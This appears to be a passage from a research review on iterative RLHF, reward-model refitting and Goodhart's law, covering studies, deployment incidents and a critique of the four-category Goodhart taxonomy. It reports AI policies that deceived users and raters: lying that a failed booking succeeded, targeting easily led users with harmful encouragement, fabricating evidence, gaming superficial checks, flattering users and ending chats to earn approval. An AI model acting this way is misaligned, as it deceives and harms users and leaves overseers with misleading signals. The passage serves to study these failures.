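Policies trained further from the previous round's version often did not recover from overoptimization. In one set-up they overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policies' answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a policy sometimes writes, so a better reward model may no longer help a policy that has stopped writing good ones. Starting from a blend of old and new policies improved the average score, but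 the worst runs still did not recover.

Collecting comparisons in every round is expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs whose answers the policy had become more likely to write. If the policy has become twice as likely to write one answer in a pair and three times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. On a summarization task, a gold model preferred the final policy's summaries to reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent after ordinary training.

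It is unclear how much of this came from the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one run of each version, that change alone raised the success rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent. To keep the weights from varying wildly, they raised them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that should count 1,000 times as much counted less than 1 per cent more. Reweighting also cannot supply judgements of answers the starting policy never wrote.

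### Accurate judgements and a reward model that is too simple

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that refitting creates a problem of its own, because the policy and the reward model each change in response to the other. This process can go wrong even if every judgement is right.

Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length y, in hundreds of words, and equals 4y − y². The best length is then 200 words. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points per hundred words, and each refit sets that number to match the quality of the current answers.

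| Length of current answers | True quality | Points per hundred words after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 1 |
| 400 words | 0 | 0 |

Longer answers keep earning more reward until they reach 400 words, where they are worthless. The reward model is then stable and perfectly accurate about the answers it is given. Letting it add a constant to every score would solve the problem, because a line fitted to answers of around 300 words would then slope downwards, and the policy would learn to shorten them.

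Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, 2026) found a similar failure in a simulation where they knew the true quality of every answer. They repeatedly refitted the reward model, a small neural network, to the 50 most recent answers. The policy at first approached the best answer, then drifted away from it. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often gave much better results.

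They train the policy to account for its effect on the next reward model. If the current reward model scores an answer too highly, refitting to accurate judgements will lower that score, so they penalize the answer in advance. They tested this on a language model with about a billion parameters, using another language model as the rater. On 817 factual questions, a separate AI judge preferred the corrected policy's answer to the ordinary policy's 440 times and the reverse 256 times, with the rest tied. That version had access to the rater while choosing which answers to learn from. A more practical version without this access won 242 to 201. The test compared the two methods, so it is not evidence that ordinary refitting made the language model worse over time.

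Refitting also relies on accurate judgements from raters. If an answer misleads them, refitting will raise the score of similar answers and so encourage more of them. The simulated recommender that planned ahead had the same kind of incentive to change its users.

### Answers that mislead the judges

A gold model is right by definition, but human raters make mistakes, and a policy can learn to cause them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF raised performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, while actual performance fell by 1.8 points. The model had learned to invent evidence, to argue consistently from bad premises, and to write unreadable code that passed superficial checks. Asking the same people for new comparisons would probably not have helped, because they would have applied the same standards and preferred the misleading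 answers again.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues collected new ratings in every round. A language model played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the policy directly on these ratings. There was no separate reward model to go out of date, so any failure had to come mainly from the ratings.

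In one setting, the policy called a tool to book a ticket for the user, and the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the policy learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for self-destructive plans, and the policy learned to encourage those plans. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though the starting model had already been through safety training.

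The policy could also learn to treat some users differently from others. In the counselling setting, the researchers made only 2 per cent of users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users background details suggesting they were easily led. The policy encouraged harmful behavior in this group and gave the other users appropriate advice. Because the group was so small, its harmful responses would barely change an average over all users.

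Williams and colleagues then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from lying about the ticket, but the policy learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In the counselling setting, adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it improved scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could make such a model look safer than it was.

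All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose ones who would reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how common such ratings are. The users also kept the same standards throughout. Their standards came closest to changing in a setting where the policy persuaded hesitant users to do something harmful, and they rated the policy well afterwards because they had enjoyed doing it. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

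### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

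Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

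This is good evidence that users can give high ratings to a model its developer comes to regard as worse. It is weaker evidence that the ratings made the model worse, since OpenAI changed several things at once and gave no figures. The company also withdrew the model before another round of training could build on it. OpenAI does report that far more users were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, as "AI and society have co-evolved". Its account doesn't establish how much ChatGPT caused this change, or whether people had come to like flattery more.

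A trial at Meta better isolated the effect of users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would get a heart from the user, as about one in a thousand does. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and randomly assigned users to them.

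| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. With the largest weight on hearts, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and said it again when the user kept writing. New data might well correct this error, because users are unlikely to give an unwanted goodbye a heart, but Han and colleagues tested only one round.

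Meta has also run the full loop on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations, refitted its reward models, and trained a new chat model. The main reward came from paid annotators' comparisons. Models of user behavior, such as whether the person kept chatting, helped select training examples. Seven of the eight versions that followed the public launch raised engagement in week-long randomized tests.

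Version 12 was the exception. Its reward model scored the new answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from users, but on only 43.7 per cent of prompts from internal testers. Engagement among people who used the chatbot fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the reward model beyond the range where its scores were reliable, and they now treat a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again. Training for each version began from the same general-purpose model, which may be why one bad round did no lasting damage. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy is safest.

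Refitting thus kept working for longer here than in the four-round simulations, at least at raising engagement. A week of engagement data cannot show whether it made the characters better for the people talking to them. The tests could also have missed a change in users, because both groups had already used earlier versions of the product, just as people in the Facebook feed trial had already used the ordinary feed.

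### If the judges change too

Suppose raters who have never met a flattering chatbot would value flattery at s, and raters who are used to one value it at s + bf, where f is the reward model's current weight on flattery and b is how strongly that weight changes their judgment. This is Hardt's model of feedback with a stable signal. If b is 0, one refit corrects any earlier error and sets the weight to s. With repeated refits, the weight settles at 2s if b is 0.5 and at 10s if b is 0.9. If raters grow tired of flattery, b is negative and the weight settles below s.

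In all of these cases, the reward model ends up predicting the raters' current judgements correctly, so testing it on new comparisons would not reveal the problem. None of the experiments above estimates b. But Han and colleagues' reward model predicted differences in hearts between ten versions of Meta's chatbot with a correlation of 0.95, which is a weak sign that what users gave hearts to stayed fairly steady over those releases.

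A developer could measure b more directly by mixing a fixed set of old answer pairs into each new round of comparisons. If experienced raters begin to judge these pairs differently while new recruits do not, exposure to the model is probably changing the experienced raters' standards. The same test would work on users if the developer compared heavy users with people randomly assigned to wait for access.

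Even a b of zero would not help with the failed booking, because the users' ratings were wrong from the start. The developer would need to show the raters the booking system's error message, or check for a ticket before counting the thumbs-up.

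## Does the loop fit the four Goodhart categories?

Refitting a reward model can repair one kind of failure and entrench another, so a developer needs to know which kind a loop is producing. The best-known classification is the four categories Garrabrant proposed in 2017. He wrote that there were "(at least) four" mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant repeated the phrase when they developed the categories a year later. They also warned that the categories don't match the original discussions of Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and similar ideas, because nobody had stated those ideas formally. A loop could therefore fall outside all four categories and still be what Goodhart had in mind.

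### The categories and their simple models

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator, who could be a bank, a school or anyone else who acts on a metric. The regulator cares about a goal, G, but can see only the metric, M, which serves as a proxy for G. In the simplest version, the regulator selects cases in which M is above a threshold.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so cases with a high M tend to have high noise too. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a case that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal. Picking the highest score is still the best choice available, but the result will on average be worse than the score suggests.

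Extremal Goodhart has two subtypes. In model insufficiency, the regulator fits too simple a relationship, such as a straight line through the early part of a curve. The line works for ordinary cases but not for the extreme ones that selection favors. In a change of regime, the relationship changes at some point a, with G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a formula that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

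Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. In causal Goodhart, the regulator intervenes, and the intervention changes how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three subtypes:

- The regulator changes a shared cause of the metric and the goal. If a teacher drills students in general test-taking skills, which affect their scores on two different tests, a score on one test may become a worse guide to the score on the other.
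- The regulator changes an intermediary that links the goal to the metric. Suppose knowledge affects grades only through homework. If a teacher hands out the completed homework, grades no longer reflect knowledge.
- The regulator changes the metric directly, like a teacher who alters the grades.

In adversarial Goodhart, the failure is caused by someone whose goals differ from the regulator's and who may select cases in anticipation of the regulator's later selection. In the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call Campbell's law, the regulator's metric is G + X, and the other person favors cases that have both a high X and something they want. For instance, a loan broker might notice that a bank rewards long credit histories and send it the applicants who have long histories and pay the broker the highest fees.

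The other adversarial subtypes are cobra effects, which begin when the regulator offers a reward for the metric. In a normal cobra effect, people find a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some residents began breeding rats. In a non-causal cobra effect, people raise the metric only through selection. For example, a school that gets money for high average scores might admit stronger students.

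In the forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reader objected that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability among very tall people, but it was imperfect before anyone used it to choose players, so the relationship hasn't collapsed. The reader added that Garrabrant defined some categories by their statistics and the adversarial one by the people involved, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover everything. Manheim replied that failures involving several parties are really single-party failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, a single failure can belong to both the adversarial category, which identifies who caused it, and one of the others, which identify how the metric failed.

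### The case that the four categories already cover the loop

Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example is very close to a performative prediction. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, then builds so many in one area that they slow the wind there. The power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so if the windmills slow it by a fifth, each one has only about half the expected power to draw on. The model could have been perfectly accurate before construction began. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this kind of failure can happen without uncertainty or any misunderstanding of the original relationship, because the regulator's action is enough to cause it.

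A bank that sets interest rates from predicted defaults is in much the same position. By definition, the distribution map D(θ) describes the result of deploying the model θ, which is an intervention.

The loop also seems to pass Garrabrant's own test for causal Goodhart. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he explained that causal failures disappear if people only look for cases where the proxy is already high, instead of trying to raise it. Similarly, a bank could run a new model in secret, recording its predictions without acting on them. Borrowers would have nothing to respond to, so the performative shift would disappear, but ordinary prediction errors would remain.

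The adversarial category covers people who respond on purpose. An applicant who opens extra credit lines to raise their score has found an additional cause of a high score, as in a cobra effect. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the additional cause is gaming ability.

Repeating the loop might then add nothing new to the four categories. A bank that changes its borrowers, retrains its model and changes them again has made the same mistake twice. Manheim and Garrabrant also say that their categories often occur together. The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't need a history because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, its population has no memory of earlier models.

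This is a good argument, but it uses "causal" more broadly than Garrabrant did. In the original version, someone tries to raise the proxy by a method that doesn't raise the goal, whereas the bank isn't trying to raise anyone's predicted risk. Even the windmills don't match any of the three causal subtypes exactly. The nearest subtype is a change to a shared cause, since the wind determines both the measured speed and the power output. But the planner slows the wind by accident.

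### The case that they leave something out

A self-fulfilling prediction can do harm while strengthening a statistical relationship. Such a case doesn't fit Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship.

Suppose a bank labels one group of borrowers high-risk and another low-risk, but 10 per cent of each group would default at the ordinary interest rate, so the labels don't predict default. The bank then charges the "high-risk" group more, and 13 per cent of them default. Now the labels predict default, but only because the bank acted on them.

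The same thing can happen in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from tumor growth rate, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

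The table adds invented numbers for two groups of equal size. The last row is the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model sorts people. It is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
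| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model sorts patients better because using it has made the second group die sooner. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model whose probabilities are accurate both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments, because deploying it either didn't change the hospital's decisions or changed them only where treatment makes no difference.

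*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) lists three kinds of performativity distinguished by the sociologist MacKenzie. Performativity is generic if people use a model, effective if using it changes what they do, and Barnesian if using it makes the world more like the model. The Barnesian kind is nearly the opposite of a collapse. MacKenzie and Millo's account of the Black–Scholes formula in the 1970s describes an example.

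A collapse can also be harmless. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied a goal and a metric error that both follow bell curves, with the goal varying more than the error. As selection on the metric becomes stricter, the correlation between metric and goal among the selected cases falls to zero, but the goal's average keeps rising without limit. They call this benign Goodhart and reserve "strong" Goodhart for cases in which optimizing the metric drives the goal to its minimum. A definition based on collapse therefore includes some harmless cases and leaves out some harmful ones.

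Defenders of the four categories could reply that the radiotherapy example compares the wrong quantities, because the hospital treated accuracy as a proxy for benefit to patients, and accuracy rose while survival fell. This reply works only if accuracy was a good guide to benefit before the hospital relied on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that good performance on past records, even in an outside validation study, doesn't guarantee that using a model will help patients. In that case accuracy was already a poor proxy.

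The goal can also change, as when a news app leads its readers to prefer celebrity stories. Manheim and Garrabrant, however, treat the goal as a fixed function of the state of the world. If clicks still track what readers currently want, the relationship between the measure and the goal hasn't collapsed, even though the goal has changed.

Finally, their simple models end after one round, with a metric that never changes. They mention evolution in a footnote, as a kind of selection in which each generation comes from the survivors of the last, but even there nobody refits the metric to the survivors. This seems the least serious of the three gaps, because someone could add more rounds to their models without changing the definition of a Goodhart effect, whereas self-fulfilling harm conflicts with that definition.

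### The case that the loop is a process

The loop as a whole has no single category, because a bank could run into all four kinds of failure in four years. In the first year, it approves the applicants with the highest scores, some of whom scored well by luck, and more of them default than it expected (regressional). In the second, applicants learn the formula and open extra accounts (adversarial). In the third, the bank refits its model and raises some borrowers' rates, which causes more defaults (causal). In the fourth, it offers top scorers much larger loans than it has ever made, and the old relationship between score and repayment no longer holds (extremal).

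You also can't predict from the categories what repeated refitting will do. In the earlier election example, repeated correction led to an accurate forecast when underdog voters responded weakly, but moved the forecast away from an accurate one when they responded strongly. Both cases are causal failures, but they differ in the strength of the response, which doesn't appear in any of the four simple models.

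John and colleagues describe a related process, the "proxy treadmill". Someone finds an easy way to raise a proxy, the regulator demands more of it or adds new criteria, and the search for another easy way begins. Their example from biology involves no intentions. In early pregnancy, mothers' bodies used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was healthy. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, and over many generations they began producing enormous amounts of it, which mothers' bodies now require.

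John and colleagues expect such systems to be unstable and to grow more complicated, whereas Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can stabilize. The theory of retraining assumes that the population responds to each model in a fixed way. On a treadmill, people keep inventing new tricks, so their response changes and any balance may be temporary. The Kenyan experiment gave participants too little time with each rule to show which assumption is more realistic for credit scores. A treadmill also requires some conflict of interest, so it wouldn't explain a traffic jam.

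Calling the loop a process doesn't help much in predicting what will go wrong. The coin forecaster's loop settled on a correct forecast and harmed nobody. The bank's mislabeled borrowers suffered a harm that might not fit any of the categories. A loop can produce any of the four failures, something else, or no failure, so we still have to look at what happened in each round to find out which.

### Six cases compared

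In the table, acting strategically means changing one's behavior in order to get a better score or decision.

| Case | What broke | Who or what caused it | Did anyone act strategically? | Did it need repetition? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic forecast | The match between forecast and actual travel times | Drivers following the advice | No | No | Causal |
| Loan pricing | The bank's estimate of default at the ordinary rate, though its labels became more predictive | The bank's higher rates | No | No | Causal, if harm without a collapse counts |
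| Authorized-user accounts | The link between account history and reliability | People who buy or sell places on cards, and relatives who share them | Buyers did, but many relatives probably didn't | No | Adversarial or causal |
| Recommender | Possibly nothing, though users' tastes may change | The items the system shows | Not necessarily | Yes, the same users have to return | None |
| Model collapse | The match between generated and original data | Sampling error, and a preference for typical output | No | Yes | Regressional in each round |
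| Reward model refitting | The link between reward and quality | Training the policy to score highly | Perhaps the policy | No, one round is enough | Mostly extremal |

The traffic forecast fits causal Goodhart well, because it fails when drivers use it and none of them is trying to influence it.

The authorized-user accounts support Manheim's reply to his critic. A stranger who buys a place on someone's card and a child added by a parent both get a higher score through the same mechanism, which doesn't directly make them more reliable. Only the stranger's case is clearly adversarial, because the stranger is gaming the score, while the parent may not be thinking about scores at all.

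John and colleagues include social media among their examples of proxy failure. Clicks are the proxy for entertainment, and videos compete for clicks. This competition explains why misleading headlines spread, but it doesn't cover changes in what people find entertaining. The trials on Facebook and X didn't measure such changes directly.

Model collapse is hard to classify. Each model overfits, meaning that it learns the accidents of its sample along with the real pattern. This mixture of signal and noise looks regressional, but Garrabrant listed many cases of overfitting under extremal Goodhart. Collapse happens only because the next model is trained on those accidents, and none of the simple models of the four Goodhart categories includes that step.

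Only the recommender and model collapse examples need more than one round, so repetition can't be what makes a failure performative. It does largely determine whether the failure shrinks, grows or becomes harder to notice. In the loan example, refitting hides the bank's mistake by making the predictions more accurate.

### Two other ways of sorting the failures

Gao and colleagues assigned their own results to the four categories in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their formula for the true score, d(α − β log d), they connect α with regressional Goodhart and β mostly with extremal Goodhart. They reason that if the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, quality would keep rising as the score rose, only more slowly. In the experiments, quality rose and then fell, so such noise couldn't be the whole explanation. They think the policy's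 answers had moved outside the range where the reward model was reliable.

They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They also thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. Williams and colleagues later trained a policy that learned to lie about failed bookings. This comes closer to adversarial Goodhart, though training could have produced the lie without anything like a plan.

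These assignments are reasonable interpretations, but the experiments didn't isolate the categories, which would be difficult. Suppose a policy's answers get longer without getting better. This is extremal Goodhart if longer answers are better up to a point and the policy has passed it. It is causal Goodhart if informative answers tend to be long but length itself doesn't improve an answer. The scores alone may look the same in both cases.

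In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz presents a rival scheme, based on a colleague's ideas, that starts from the regulator's mistake. The regulator may be wrong about what causes what (structure), about the form of the relationship (function), or about how chance factors vary (randomness). Each mistake can arise because the regulator learned something false, because the world has since changed, or because the regulator's own action made a true belief false. Mateusz calls this last case a non-interference failure.

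This comes closer to describing performativity than any of Garrabrant's categories. Mateusz points out, though, that no action can break a complete causal diagram, because a complete diagram would already include the action's effects. The windmill planner's diagram was incomplete because it lacked an arrow from windmills to wind.

Mateusz also defines failure more broadly than Manheim and Garrabrant do. A Goodhart failure occurs when an action disappoints and the regulator, on learning this, can see that a different action would have been better. The bank with the meaningless labels meets this definition even though its labels became more predictive, so Mateusz's scheme fits loan pricing better. It doesn't fit the recommender, because it uses one fixed set of preferences to judge every action. It also assumes that learning ends before action begins. Mateusz expects the ideas to extend to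 continuous learning but leaves that for later work.

### Choosing a remedy

If the loop is mainly causal Goodhart, the remedy is to estimate the effect of an action before taking it. The planner needs to know how much each new windmill slows the wind, and the bank needs a separate prediction of default for each interest rate, preferably from randomly assigned rates like those in the Mexican study. Ordinary retraining isn't enough because it ignores the action's effect on the outcome. Garrabrant suggested keeping the proxy secret from adversaries, though he doubted this would work against very capable ones. Secrecy helped in Kenya, but it can't prevent defaults by borrowers who can't afford a higher payment.

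If the categories leave out self-fulfilling harm, the regulator also has to monitor something other than accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This would catch the radiotherapy mistake, which would score well on an accuracy check. A trial of a recommender would still leave the earlier problem of whether to go by users' old tastes or their new ones.

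If the loop is a process, the regulator has to manage the whole cycle and diagnose each round separately. For example, according to Gao and colleagues' formula, refitting a reward model reduces the extremal part of the problem but not the regressional part. They didn't test this prediction, but it suggests that a developer who has already refitted several times may gain more from a better reward model than from refitting again.

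*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* goes further and proposes that institutions engage continuously with deployed models instead of looking for an equilibrium. That seems too strong when people respond weakly, because a few rounds of retraining may then reach one with little effort. The proposal is more persuasive where people keep finding new ways to game the model. Even then, the result need not be hopeless. John and colleagues note that medicines became far safer over the twentieth century, even as drug companies and their regulators kept responding to each other's moves.

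A bank can act before deciding which of these views is correct. It could randomly vary the interest rate for a small share of its borrowers. Comparing the results at different rates would show how many defaults the higher rate causes and whether charging it makes money. Repeating the trial each year would show whether borrowers' response is changing.
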